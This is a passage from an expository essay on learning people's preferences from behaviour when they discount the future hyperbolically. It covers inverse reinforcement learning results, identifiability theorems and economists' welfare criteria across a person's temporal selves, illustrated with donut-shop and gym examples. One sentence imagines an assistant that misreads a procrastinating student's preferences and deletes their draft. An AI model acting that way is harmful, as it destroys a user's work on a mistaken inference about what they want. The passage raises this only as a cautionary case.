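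A time-consistent person who wanted a donut would have gone to the closer shop, and one who wanted the café would have kept walking. The model therefore infers that either Alice's choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, the café must be good enough for her to set out for it but not good enough for her to resist the donut. If half of the café's value comes on arrival and the other half one step later, its total value must be between about 7.5 and 17.1. Beth's detour puts the total between 8.7 and 17.1. It can't be higher, because a better café would have let her walk past the donuts without giving in.

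Evans and colleagues then gave the model three walks by the same person, who went to a donut shop twice and took the long route to the café once. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) to the person preferring the café, and this rose when they lowered the prior probability of high noise. A model that assumed no time inconsistency inferred that the person prefers donuts and treated the walk to the café as noise. The 0.59 is close to even, which is reasonable given only three walks.

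They also compared the model with human judges:

- They told 120 people that a walker knew the area and had chosen the café before. These judges gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation (Alice) or avoiding it (Beth).
- They asked 71 others to explain a single walk without this background. The most common explanations were false beliefs, such as not knowing about the closer donut shop, and ordinary preferences, such as liking one donut shop more. The model also ranked these above temptation, which fits only a narrow range of values.
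- They showed 50 people the three walks, and 54 percent inferred that the walker preferred the café.

The last comparison is weaker than it looks because an even split falls within the reported margin of 7 points, and the share of judges who chose an option doesn't measure how likely they thought it was. If every judge had thought the café 59 percent likely, all 50 would have chosen it. The walkers were also fictional, so the study could test whether the model's inferences matched people's, but not whether either were correct. Evans and colleagues say that researchers need a better standard than human judgment.

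### Learning the discount function itself

Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, worked on the opposite problem, inferring the discount function when the rewards are known. Their method uses the moments when a person switches from one action to another. The old action is better just before a switch and the new one is better just after, so the two must have equal value at the switch. The method searches for the discount function that makes the two values as close as possible at every observed switch.

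They use a more flexible function, 1/(1+kt)^n, which is the ordinary hyperbolic function when n = 1. As in Sozou's theory, the weight on a reward at time t is the chance that the rewards have not stopped by then, when the person doesn't know the hazard rate. If rewards can go on forever, n must be above 1 for their total value to be finite.

In one of their two tasks, a simulated person can spend their income for immediate reward or invest it for interest. The person spends at first, because the rewards may soon stop, and invests once the risk seems low enough. With n = 3 and k = 1, and ignoring a cap on the account, a unit invested at time t is worth the interest rate times (1 + t)/2, while a unit spent is worth 1. The person therefore switches at time 3 if the interest rate is 0.5, and at time 7 if it is 0.25. A learner that saw both switches could recover n and k by solving 1/k + 3 = 2(n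 − 1) and 1/k + 7 = 4(n − 1), whose only solution is n = 3 and k = 1.

In the other task, the person moves a point along a line, with a small reward nearby and a larger one further away. Schultheis and colleagues generated switching times for both tasks, added random errors, and tested a grid of values for the two parameters. The fit was best near the true values, and the gradients, which the learner uses to adjust its estimate, mostly pointed towards them. They present these results as maps over the grid, not as estimates with error margins, so it is hard to say how accurate the method would be. They planned experiments with people but had not yet run any.

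The simulated person plans from the start to spend first and invest later, and keeps to that plan, like the person in Sozou's model who learns from survival. *Decoupling Time and Risk* follows Schultheis and colleagues in criticising Fedus and colleagues' hyperbolic agent because its policy does not depend on elapsed time. A policy that does can keep to a plan under any discount function. That is useful for building agents, but a learner that assumed people had such policies would misread Alice, who abandons her plan without learning anything new.

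### What a correct model leaves open

Skalse and Abate ask how much a learner could find out about a person's rewards under ideal conditions. Their learner knows the person's discount function, type and noise level, and has watched long enough to know the exact probability of every action in every state. Since these probabilities depend only on differences in value between actions, a change to the rewards that shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount doesn't affect behaviour.

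In the gym example, the naive member initially values buying the membership 1 more than going home, but at the door values exercising 1 less than going home. Many other sets of rewards produce the same two gaps.

| Benefit of exercise | Effort | Buying the membership | Gap at the start | Gap at the door | Best plan without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (true) | −16 | −1 | 1 | −1 | Buy and exercise, worth 13 |
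| 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | Buy and go home, worth 1 |
| 60 | −31 | −3.5 | 1 | −1 | Buy and exercise, worth 25.5 |

The second row describes someone who enjoys buying memberships and gets nothing from exercise. This person would behave exactly like the real member, so a learner designed to help the member act as they would without discounting could not determine whether to encourage exercise.

For people who discount exponentially, this kind of ambiguity is usually harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell described it in 1999 as potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The values of all actions in a state then shift by the same amount, so the best policy for that γ stays the same. Skalse and Abate extend the idea to other discount functions. Let Q(s, a) be the value a naive person gives to action a, assuming that they will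 carry out their current plan afterwards. Two reward functions differ by naive potential shaping if

Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

for every state and action. To get from the first row of the table to the second, Φ is 30 in the state after exercising and 0 elsewhere. Sophisticated potential shaping has the same form, but Q assumes that the person correctly foresees their later choices.

Skalse and Abate prove that a reward function with this property exists for any choice of Φ, and that one can find it by working backwards from the last step. They also prove that a naive person's behaviour determines the rewards up to naive potential shaping and no further, and that the corresponding result holds for a sophisticated person.

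They then consider a learner that observes someone with one discount function, d₁, and wants to know what the same rewards would imply under another, d₂. Two theorems show when the ambiguity gets in the way:

- If d₁ and d₂ differ at any delay that can occur, there is some environment in which every reward function has a rival. The rival produces the same behaviour under d₁ but different behaviour under d₂.
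- If d₁(1)/d₁(0) differs from d₂(1)/d₂(0), every reward function has such a rival in almost every environment. The environment only needs one state, other than the final one, that the person can make more or less likely by what they do. In the gym example, that state is standing at the door with a membership.

The rewards inferred from a person's behaviour are too ambiguous to determine the best policy for an exponential discounter with discount factor γ unless the person's first-step discount ratio, d₁(1)/d₁(0), equals γ. This ratio is 1/(1+k) for a hyperbolic discounter and βδ for a beta-delta discounter. Without present bias, the beta-delta discounter's ratio would be δ, which differs from βδ whenever β is below 1. So even a learner that knew β and δ exactly could not, in general, work out from behaviour in one environment what the person would do without the bias.

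An equal first-step ratio does not guarantee the right policy either. With k = 1 the ratio is 0.5, so the second theorem does not rule out finding the best policy for an exponential discounter with γ = 0.5. But hyperbolic and exponential weights differ from the second step on, which is enough to give the wrong policy in the gym example. With γ = 0.5, the true rewards imply staying away from the gym, while the second row of the table implies buying a membership.

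The theorems cover only episodic tasks, which always end within a fixed number of steps, so they don't apply to an app that someone might use indefinitely. Skalse and Abate also don't establish which type of agent best describes people, or what happens when the learner assumes the wrong discount function.

They also do not characterise the ambiguity exactly for resolute people, whose choices in the same situation can depend on when they made their plan. Suppose someone with k = 1 can have 2 at once or 3 one step later. If they plan at the moment of choice, the values are 2 and 1.5, and they take the 2. If they planned two steps earlier, the values were 0.67 and 0.75, and they wait for the 3. The learner therefore needs information about when the person made the plan as well as what they did.

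The rivals may also be implausible, since Skalse and Abate prove only that every reward function has at least one. Few people enjoy buying a gym membership for its own sake, and a learner that assumed this from the start could rule out the second row. It would have more trouble choosing between a benefit of 30 and one of 60.

The theorems also concern behaviour in a single environment, and observing the person in other environments can help. Suppose the gym asked the naive member, one step ahead, to make a binding choice between exercising and going home. Exercising would be worth 2 more than going home with the true rewards, 0.5 less with the second row and 4.5 more with the third, so the odds of choosing to exercise would differ. Rawat and Rust report a more general result from 2022. If actions have sufficiently different consequences across environments, meaning that the tables of transition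 probabilities are linearly independent, the learned rewards will carry over to new environments even when the data don't fully identify them. Econometricians use the same kind of variation to identify discount factors.

### When nobody knows the bias

The methods so far assume a particular kind of bias. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and biases. The learner can already predict the person's behaviour perfectly and only has to infer the reward function and planner behind it.

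Any reward function will fit the observed behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the rewards and produces that behaviour. An assistant that acts on one of these explanations takes a large risk, because whatever it does, its loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour is at least half the worst possible loss.

Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity does not help here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and some contain almost nothing else. Applied to Alice, who walked towards the café and ended up with a donut, they include:

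- Alice has no preferences and simply follows this path.
- Alice wants to take exactly the steps she took, for their own sake.
- Alice wants to avoid each of those steps and always does the opposite of what she wants.

Most people would say that Alice wanted the café and gave in to temptation. This explanation needs a longer program because it also has to specify which parts of her behaviour are wishes and which are lapses. Reversing both the planner and the rewards gives another explanation of about the same length, in which Alice is trying to avoid the café and is bad at it. The argument is only partly formal because program length depends on the programming language, and a language designed for the purpose could express the sensible explanation in a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term that nobody has defined precisely.

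They conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions about what counts as a bias and what counts as a genuine wish, which it cannot get from observation. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Evans and colleagues' model makes such assumptions too. It allows only certain beliefs and types of discounting, and it treats an option's undiscounted value as what the walker really prefers. The 0.59 therefore depends on those assumptions as well as on the three walks. It may still be right, but a learner with different assumptions could reach another answer from the same walks.

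### Learning the bias from examples

Assuming the wrong bias can also lead a learner to infer the wrong preferences. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a learner that assumed hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

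Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the learner knows the person's rewards in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. Without either of these last two assumptions, the learner could still conclude that the person was trying to do as badly as possible.

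In one study, researchers trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people turned rewards into movements on a grid. Some of these people were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, some misjudged the risk of slipping, and some looked only a few steps ahead. The researchers then kept the network fixed and adjusted the rewards in a new task until the network's behaviour matched the person's.

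Shah and colleagues found that learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned inaccurately, and the resulting loss "dwarfed" the gain. An exact planning algorithm with a slightly wrong model of rationality did better than the learned planner, even when the learner was given the rewards in some tasks. Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground between learning everything from data and assuming a known bias.

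*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also uses tasks with known rewards, but proposes leaving out the planner and training a model to infer rewards directly from behaviour. Someone still has to provide the known rewards, which is the hard part when the person is tempted. If researchers label Alice's walk by asking her at the start, they will record that she prefers the café. If they ask her at the door of the donut shop, they may record that she prefers the donut. The trained model would then apply whichever answer they chose to everyone else.

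### What a right or wrong model is worth

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) measured how much a correct model of a bias helps. It simulated people with several biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control. In 20 small random worlds, the learner had to work out which of 64 reward functions a person had. With enough data and a correct model of the bias, the learner did better than it did with a perfectly rational person in at least one setting of every bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses.

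Bias can make preferences easier to infer because rational people with different preferences often do the same thing. In a driving simulation, Chan and colleagues gave each driver one of four sets of preferences. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead always merged between the two cars in front, so the learner found out almost nothing from watching them. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead overtook by going off the road if they cared enough about speed. Watching them gave the learner 0.696 nats of information out of the 1.386 needed to identify the preferences with certainty, about as much as narrowing four possibilities down to two.

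The same happens with the donut shop. A consistent person who doesn't discount walks to the café whenever it is worth more than the donut, so the walk shows only that the café is worth more than 2. Alice's walk shows that it is worth between 7.5 and 17.1. The learner needs to know k and the value of the donut to calculate that range, so the benefit depends on having the right model.

When Chan and colleagues' learner treated biased people as noisily rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior beliefs. For example, a short-sighted person might walk to a small nearby reward because they can't see the larger one further away, and the learner would conclude that the two rewards were almost equally good. Approximate models of the bias did much better. A learner that was given the type of bias but not its strength usually beat the one that assumed noisy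 rationality, and so did a learner that assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness.

These results are weaker evidence about present bias than they seem. Chan and colleagues' simulated hyperbolic discounter uses a one-step rule. When the only reward comes at the end, each step of waiting turns a value V into V/(1+kV). This function increases with V, so the better of two options stays better however long the wait. Their agent therefore discounts steeply but has no reason to abandon a plan, and the study did not test naive or sophisticated people.

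*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that assuming the wrong noise level in the model of a person's choices only rescales the inferred rewards. If a person's choices are twice as consistent as the learner assumes, the learner infers that they care twice as much about everything as they do, but it still ranks their options correctly. The loss grows with the square of the error, so small errors have little effect.

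Errors from misjudging a person's beliefs can also fade. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) studies a learner that watches someone still finding out which of several options pays best. When the learner misjudged how uncertain the person was at the start, its errors were largest early on and generally shrank as the person gained experience. The learner also made errors when it used the wrong formula for how the person's estimates turn into choices.

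A wrong model of how people plan is more dangerous because the learner may not notice it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when people don't choose in the way the model assumes, the model still implies a well-defined reward function, but it need not be the person's own. The learner with the donut data is in this position, and the fit doesn't reveal the problem because its estimate of 0.85 exactly reproduces the seven visits out of ten.

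Models of bias can also go out of date. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that earlier work on human errors, including that of Evans and colleagues, assumes that people's behaviour follows a fixed pattern. But people can learn about their own bias, as some gym members did when they saw a record of their past visits. If Alice noticed that she kept ending up with a donut, she might start taking Beth's route. A learner that had already classified her as naive might explain the detour by inferring that she had come to prefer longer walks.

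## Which of a person's selves should count?

A learner that knew a person's rewards, discounting and foresight exactly would still have to decide which of their conflicting rankings to act on. In economics, a welfare criterion is a rule for judging how well off someone is. The gym example from Skalse and Abate is small enough to test the main criteria. It has three temporal selves: the buyer who decides about the membership, the member at the door who decides whether to exercise, and the later self who gets the benefit. The table shows what each outcome is worth to each self, using the weights 1/(1+t) and ignoring anything already past.

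| | Never buy | Buy and go home | Buy and exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Member at the door | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Later self | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Total without discounting | 0 | −1 | 13 |

The naive member buys a membership and then goes home without exercising, which is worse for the buyer than never buying and doesn't benefit any other self. The dispute is about whether exercising is better than never buying, because exercising is better for the buyer and the later self but worse for the member at the door.

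### Removing the bias

O'Donoghue and Rabin treat present bias as a lapse, so they use the long-run criterion, which judges a person's welfare by their preferences with present bias removed (β set to 1). With no discounting, exercising is worth 13 and is clearly the better choice.

The case for the long-run criterion is that it matches the view the person holds nearly all the time. The member at the door wants to go home today, but at that same moment would value a session one step later at −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 and want to attend it. At any given time, the person thinks every session is worth attending except the one due right then.

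Some choices are also plainly mistakes. *Internalities and Paternalism* (Rasmusen 2012) quotes the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's example of American visitors to London who get hit by traffic because they look left before stepping into the road. Nobody infers that they wanted to be hit. If present bias is like looking the wrong way, a friend who ignores the bias is respecting what the person wants.

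A pedestrian pulled back from the kerb is grateful at once, but a gym member told at the door to go in and exercise may still want to go home. The member's tiredness is a real experience, not a false belief like the pedestrian's about the traffic. Rasmusen finds it uncomfortable for an economist to override such preferences, since economists do not ordinarily call tastes illegitimate.

The criterion also needs a model that separates the bias from the rest of the discounting. The beta-delta model has a parameter for the bias, but a hyperbolic curve does not, so someone has to choose the exponential curve that replaces it. The figure of 13 assumes no discounting, which is defensible because hyperbolic weights hardly fall from one step to the next when the delay is long. But a low enough discount factor would favour staying away, as it does for a reinforcement learning agent.

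### Keeping to the first plan

Another option is to hold the person to the plan they made at the start, which Rasmusen calls the precommitment criterion. It needs no theory of which preferences are mistaken, and it serves a preference that one of the person's selves actually holds. It also matches how economists already judge the welfare of time-consistent people, by their preferences at the start. In the gym example, the criterion favours exercising, which is worth 1 to the buyer.

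The first self is also biased toward its own present. If the membership had cost 3 instead of 1, the buyer would have valued joining and exercising at −3 − 8 + 10 = −1 and not joined, although the undiscounted total would have been 11. The same bias can make the first self commit to something that a later self will suffer for. Rasmusen imagines someone who commits to climbing Mount Everest without oxygen in a year's time so that they can boast about it at a party tonight.

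It is also unclear why the first self should be the one that counts. If the rule applied afresh at every date, the member at the door would become the first self and could cancel the buyer's plan. If it applied only once, the self present when planning started would decide for all the others. Gul and Pesendorfer object that the planner would then be "forever guarding the perceived interests of the nonexistent former selves". Caliendo and Findley (2014) quote this objection in *Commitment and Welfare* before defending the criterion.

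In practice, the first plan and the long-run criterion often agree. Caliendo and Findley report that the two lead to almost the same savings in problems with many periods and typical values of β. They differ when β is unrealistically low or when there are only a few periods, as with going to the gym.

### Changes that no self opposes

Under the Pareto criterion across selves, a change is an improvement only if no self is worse off and at least one is better off. Economists apply this rule to groups of people, and Laibson and others have applied it to one person's selves. It doesn't require anyone to decide which self is right.

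By this criterion, never buying is better than buying and going home. But it cannot rank never buying against exercising, because the member at the door loses 1 by exercising. The size of the later self's gain, here 30, makes no difference. For the same reason, the criterion does not imply that the naive member, having paid, should go in. It never sacrifices one self to another, but it lets any self block a change that would make that self worse off.

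There is a formal link between this criterion and the long-run one. Take the beta-delta model, and let U_t be the utility of the self at time t, counting only the present and the future. Let W_t be the value of the same outcome with the present bias removed. The two differ only in how much they discount the future, so

W_t = U_t + (1 − β)δW_{t+1}.

Replacing W_{t+1} by the same expression for the next self, and so on, gives

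W₁ = U₁ + (1 − β)δU₂ + (1 − β)²δ²U₃ + …

Long-run welfare is therefore a weighted sum of the real selves' utilities. If β is below 1, every weight is positive, so any change that some self favours and none opposes raises the total. For example, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, exercising is worth 6 to the buyer, −1 to the member at the door and 30 to the later self. The weighted sum is 6 − 0.5 + 7.5 = 13, which equals the undiscounted total.

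Kang (2015), in *Welfare criteria for quasi-hyperbolic time preferences*, shows that efficiency by the Pareto criterion implies efficiency by the long-run criterion. *Pareto criterion and long-term perspective criterion under myopic discounting* extends this result beyond the beta-delta model and concludes that policies that make every self better off also make the person better off by their long-run preferences. The result is best read as a claim about changes, because an outcome with no Pareto improvement available may still not be best in the long run. In the gym example, never buying has no Pareto improvement, but its long-run value is 13 lower than that of exercising.

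The formula also shows that the long-run criterion amounts to a compromise among the selves who do exist. This weakens the common complaint that the criterion serves an imaginary person who never feels the pull of the present. But the compromise favors earlier selves. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, for example, each self has half the weight of the one before it.

### When every self prefers the plan

The member at the door can block exercising partly because there is only one session. Suppose the membership covers two sessions, one step apart, and each brings its benefit of 30 one step later. Someone who foresees their own behaviour expects to skip both, because at each door the session in front of them is worth −1, so they don't buy. Compare that with going to both sessions:

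| Self | Never buying | Going to both sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 0 | 3.2 |
| Member at the first session | 0 | 1 |
| Member at the second session | 0 | 29 |
| Later self | 0 | 30 |

Every self now prefers the plan to attend both sessions. At the first session, the member still dislikes going that day, but in return their next self will attend the second, which they want. The plan is a Pareto improvement on what a sophisticated person would do, although the preferences are the same as before.

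Caliendo and Findley prove a general version of this. In one of their models, a tree bears a piece of fruit each period, which a person can eat at once or leave one more period to ripen. The first self, who has nothing to eat yet, wants all the later selves to wait. Each later self wants every self but itself to wait, so without commitment the person always eats unripe fruit. With only two decision points, the first self's plan is never better for every self. With more than two decision points, it can be better for every self, and the number needed depends on β and how good unripe fruit is.

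| Value of unripe fruit, compared with ripe | β = 0.4 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 3 decision points | 11 decision points |
| Three-quarters | 6 decision points | 29 decision points |

In the other model, a person divides a cake over time. For β between 0.2 and 0.8, the first self's plan becomes better for every self once the number of decision points reaches a threshold between 4 and 9. The threshold is 4 to 6 if selves care nothing about past slices, and 8 or 9 if they count past slices in full.

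Agreement is easier with more selves because each has less control over the outcome. When there are few, each controls much of what happens and gets close to what it wants. When there are many, each controls only a small part and suffers from the impatience of all the rest. As the chain gets longer, a self's own sacrifice under the plan stays the same size, while its gain from the restraint of others keeps growing. Laibson found in 1996 that a person with an infinite horizon would make every self better off by committing to the first self's saving rate, and Goldman made a related point in 1979. Caliendo and Findley add the role of the number of selves.

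Caliendo and Findley also distinguish wanting to change a plan from regretting it. In an earlier version of their work, which models saving over a lifetime, a person of any age would like to save less from now on than the original plan requires, but wishes they had saved more than planned in the past. Caliendo and Findley compared what each self gets with what it would ideally want, and measured how much of that gap the original plan closes. If people discount the past as they do the future, the plan closes between 23 and 100 percent of the gap, depending on the self. If they ignore the past, the lowest figure is 6 percent, which is still a gain.

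This is the best defence of committing people to their plans, but some conflict between the selves remains. At the first session, the member values going to both at 1, and values skipping today and going next time at 2. They would vote for the plan over what would otherwise happen, but they would also vote to make an exception for today. The result also doesn't show that the selves would settle on the first self's plan. Caliendo and Findley say they cannot tell what the selves would agree to if they could all bargain, only that every self would prefer this plan to having none.

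The result also assumes that people are sophisticated. Caliendo and Findley leave out naive people because a naive self expects a future it won't get, and it is hard to say whether the expected or the actual future should determine how well off it is. The buyer at the gym, for example, expects an outcome worth 1 and gets one worth −1. Finally, the selves must care about one another. If each cared only about its own moment, no change to what they do anyway could help one without hurting another.

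### Compensating the self who loses

With a single session, the selves could still agree if the later self could pay the member at the door. Suppose the payoffs are in money and there is no interest. The member at the door gives half weight to the later self's money, so a payment of P is worth P − P/2 to them, and they need at least 2 to make up for their loss of 1 from exercising. The later self would pay up to 30. With a payment of 3, exercising is worth 1.5 to the buyer, 0.5 to the member at the door and 27 to the later self, so all three prefer this to never buying.

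Economists often call a change an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Rasmusen applies this test, the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, to the selves of one person. He argues that it is easier to accept in this case than between different people, because no one has to weigh one person's welfare against another's.

Rasmusen's example is smoking, which gives the smoker 1 unit of pleasure now and α units of harm in the next period. If r is the interest rate, the later self could give the smoker α/(1+r) in today's money to stop, so a ban passes the test whenever α is greater than 1 + r. β does not appear in this condition, so the test can justify a ban even for someone who discounts exponentially and never changes their mind. Rasmusen takes this to show that harm to later selves matters more to the argument than hyperbolic discounting does, but anyone who thinks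 intervention is only for people who break their own plans will see it as a flaw.

But the later self can pay the earlier one only if the person can borrow. Rasmusen first assumes that the smoker can't. When he allows unlimited borrowing, the argument for a ban again needs non-exponential discounting. He also describes Jay Bhattacharya and Darius Lakdawalla's proposal to carry out the trade through voluntary smoking licences. A buyer's later selves would face high cigarette taxes but receive a lump sum large enough to leave them better off. The Kaldor-Hicks criterion requires only that compensation be possible, so the earlier self can lose. If the later self would give $20,000 to prevent a vice that the earlier self values at $5,000, Kaldor-Hicks favours a ban even if no money changes hands, while the Pareto criterion favours it only if the later self actually pays the earlier one.

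### Refusing to rank the selves

Some economists avoid ranking selves and rely on choices alone. Bernheim and Rangel, in *Beyond revealed preference*, count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. They show that, among criteria that never overrule a person's choices, none can rank more options than theirs.

In the gym example, someone who chose in advance and could bind themselves would choose to exercise, and someone choosing at the door would go home. This criterion therefore ranks neither option above the other. If the person foresees what they will do, it ranks never buying above buying and going home, because nobody would knowingly pay 1 for nothing. But the naive member does buy and go home. To call that outcome worse, an observer has to set aside choices based on a false forecast, which means deciding which choices are mistakes.

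A criterion that never overrules a choice can end up ranking very few options. Suppose β is 0.95 per day and δ is 1, and someone can take $25 now or wait 30 days for $100, with dollars standing for well-being. Waiting looks obviously better. But suppose also that on each day of the wait they could stop early and take slightly more than 95 percent of what they would otherwise end up with the next day. Each later self would stop. A sophisticated person foresees this and expects waiting to bring only about $23 tomorrow, so they take the $25. Because they choose the $25 here even though $100 in 30 days was on offer, the criterion can't rank the $100 as better, despite the mild bias and a wait of only a month.

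Gul and Pesendorfer reject the question. In their menu model of temptation, a person has a single preference ranking, so there are no competing selves to choose between. Rubinstein asked why the first self's utility should be the basis for judging welfare, and critics of behavioural economics often quote him. Caliendo and Findley point out that he was reporting the criticism and does not share it.

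Declining to rank a person's selves is appealing because a planner who can't say which self is right has no grounds for coercing any of them. But in practice it favors whichever self is present when the decision is made. For a gym member, that is the self at the door deciding whether to go in.

### Selves who look back

The table at the start gives no weight to the past. But a person who has just finished exercising presumably cares a little about how hard it was, and how much they care changes which outcomes their selves agree on.

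Caplin and Leahy (2000), in *The Social Discount Rate*, argue that people discount the past as well as the future. Most people would rather have finished an unpleasant task last week than do it this evening, and would prefer a good meal tonight to one they had ten years ago. Forgetting has a similar effect to the risk of dying, since a meal people have forgotten matters as little to them as one they will not live to eat.

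A person's earlier and later selves can disagree even if the person discounts exponentially and never abandons a plan. Suppose someone discounts the future by 5 percent a year. Their ranking of past and future events would never change only if they also gave past events more weight than present ones, with the weight growing by 5 percent for each year further back. At thirty, they would care about four times as much about an apple they ate at three as about one they are going to eat today. If they care less than that about the past, they will regret some of their earlier choices even though they have learned nothing new. Caplin and Leahy call this retrospective time inconsistency.

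Judging a person's whole life by their preferences today has been called a "dictatorship of the present". Suppose instead that the selves of two periods count equally, and that the first self gives the second period a weight of 0.9.

| Weight the second self gives the first period | Total weight, first period | Total weight, second period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1.11 | 2.11 | 1.9 |

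The total keeps the first self's discounting only in the last row, where the second self cares more about the past than the present. In the other rows, a planner who gives weight to both selves is more patient than the first one. The less people care about their past, the more weight the planner gives the future. Even a small weight on later selves can matter. If people discount by 5 percent a year and later selves ignore the past, giving each later year's self one-twentieth of the present self's weight is enough to cancel the discounting completely.

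In the gym example, the unweighted sum of the three selves' utilities is 30 for exercising and 0 for never buying. If the selves discount the past as they do the future, the sum for exercising is 21.2. When they ignore the past, staying away has the higher weighted sum only if the weight of the member at the door is greater than the buyer's weight plus 30 times the later self's.

Caplin and Leahy acknowledge that these sums depend on what a self's utility means. If people feel happy now because they look forward to something, the benefit of 30 produces happiness more than once, and it makes sense to count it in each self's total. If they feel happy only when it arrives, adding up the selves' totals counts one pleasure several times. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin therefore propose counting only the experiences themselves, which gives 13 for exercising. Caplin and Leahy reply that judgements of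 what is good for people would then no longer reflect how those people weigh one date against another.

A planner that weights all selves equally can also be inconsistent if, as time passes, it stops counting past selves and plans afresh from the current one. Caplin and Leahy show that a planner who does this keeps to its plans only if it weights selves in a quasi-hyperbolic pattern, with extra weight on the current self. This weighting resembles present bias towards selves, but the planner needs it to avoid present bias towards experiences.

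### What philosophers say one self owes another

Economists use temporal selves as a device for modelling a single person. Derek Parfit took the idea more literally in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection rather than identity itself. These connections, such as memories, intentions and character traits that carry over time, come in degrees and usually weaken over the years.

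Parfit concluded that a person may reasonably care less about their distant future, because they will have less in common with the person who lives it. But he also concluded that a future self with a weaker connection to the present one is more like another person, and it is wrong to impose serious harm on other people for a small gain. His example is a boy who starts smoking, hardly caring that he may suffer for it fifty years later. People commonly call this imprudent, and Parfit thought it was open to moral criticism as well.

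Neither conclusion supports the gym member at the door. A person's character changes little between the effort of a session and its benefit, so a weak connection between their earlier and later selves cannot explain why they halve the benefit. That connection also does not drop sharply the moment something stops being immediate, as beta-delta weights do. Parfit's reason for discounting applies over decades, so it fits smoking or pensions better than a trip to the gym.

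Parfit also described a case in which the first plan has a strong claim. A young Russian nobleman expects to inherit a large estate and wants to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He asks her to promise not to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. Parfit suggested that she could see her promise as one made to the young man, from which the older man can't release her. Anyone who sides with the young nobleman has to explain why his ideals should outrank the convictions of the man he becomes. Siding with the gym buyer doesn't require that argument, because the member at the door still values fitness exactly as the buyer did. The two differ only in how much delay matters, and they will agree again as soon as the session is over.

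Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) considers choices that affect what a person will care about, such as taking up a career that will reshape their priorities. He proposes that the person evaluate each option by a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. His argument, which resembles the Pareto criterion, is that someone who combines their selves' utilities in another way can make a series of choices that all of those selves would expect to be worse than another available series.

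An average can rank outcomes that the Pareto criterion leaves unranked, since a large gain to one self can outweigh a small loss to another. But it requires a common scale for the utilities of different selves, and weights. Pettigrew doesn't think rationality fixes a single correct set of weights. He considers how much a future self has in common with the present one, and whether a past self made sacrifices that benefit the present one.

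At the gym, these considerations give the three selves roughly equal weights, because they are nearly the same person and share a scale. Exercising then wins by a wide margin. This result depends on who sets the weights and when, which is the approach's weak point. If each self could reset the weights when it decides, the member at the door could give nearly all the weight to themselves, and the original conflict would become a conflict about weights.

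### If steep discounting is a sensible response to uncertainty

All of these criteria assume that the selves want different things. If people discount steeply because the future is uncertain, the selves may differ only in what they know, or not at all.

Suppose the weights 1/(1+t) come from an unknown risk of losing the reward, as in Sozou's model. A person who lowers their estimate of that risk because the reward has survived so far gives the benefit a weight of 2/3 at the door instead of 1/2, so exercising is worth −16 + 20 = 4. The buyer and the member at the door then both favor exercising, and there is no need to choose between them.

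The long-run criterion can then do harm. If the effort were 22 instead of 16, exercising would be worth −2 to both the buyer and the member at the door. Without discounting, joining and exercising would still appear to be worth 7. A planner who treated the discounting as a bias and removed it would push the person into a session that both selves had good reason to refuse.

When a person discounts a benefit because of both risk and present bias, only the part due to bias should be removed. Suppose the member at the door gives the benefit a weight of 0.5 because it may not arrive and they may also be present-biased. If the real chance of getting it is 0.5, there is no bias, the expected benefit is 15, and going home is right. If the chance is 0.6, β is 0.83, the expected benefit is 18, and exercising is right. The member's choices at the door are the same in both cases, so the long-run criterion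 can't determine which choice is right until someone has separated the risk from the bias.

Other explanations of present bias change how much weight each self deserves. If distant rewards are hard to imagine, as Gabaix and Laibson propose, a gym member at the door can judge the effort of a workout better than they could when they bought the membership, and the original plan deserves less respect than the later choice. If people discount steeply because they find the calculation hard, neither self is the better judge, and the person may change their mind once someone shows them the calculation.

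## Why can a platform that wants to please its users end up feeding their impulses?

Suppose the owners of a video platform want to follow the plans a user makes for the evening, not the same user's impulse to keep scrolling at midnight. They still have to find out which videos the user values, and most of what they can measure is engagement, such as clicks, watch time and session length. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that such a platform can make its users worse off by giving them more of whatever keeps them watching, even if it isn't trying to make money from their time. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has emptied it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have wanted the bowl taken away.

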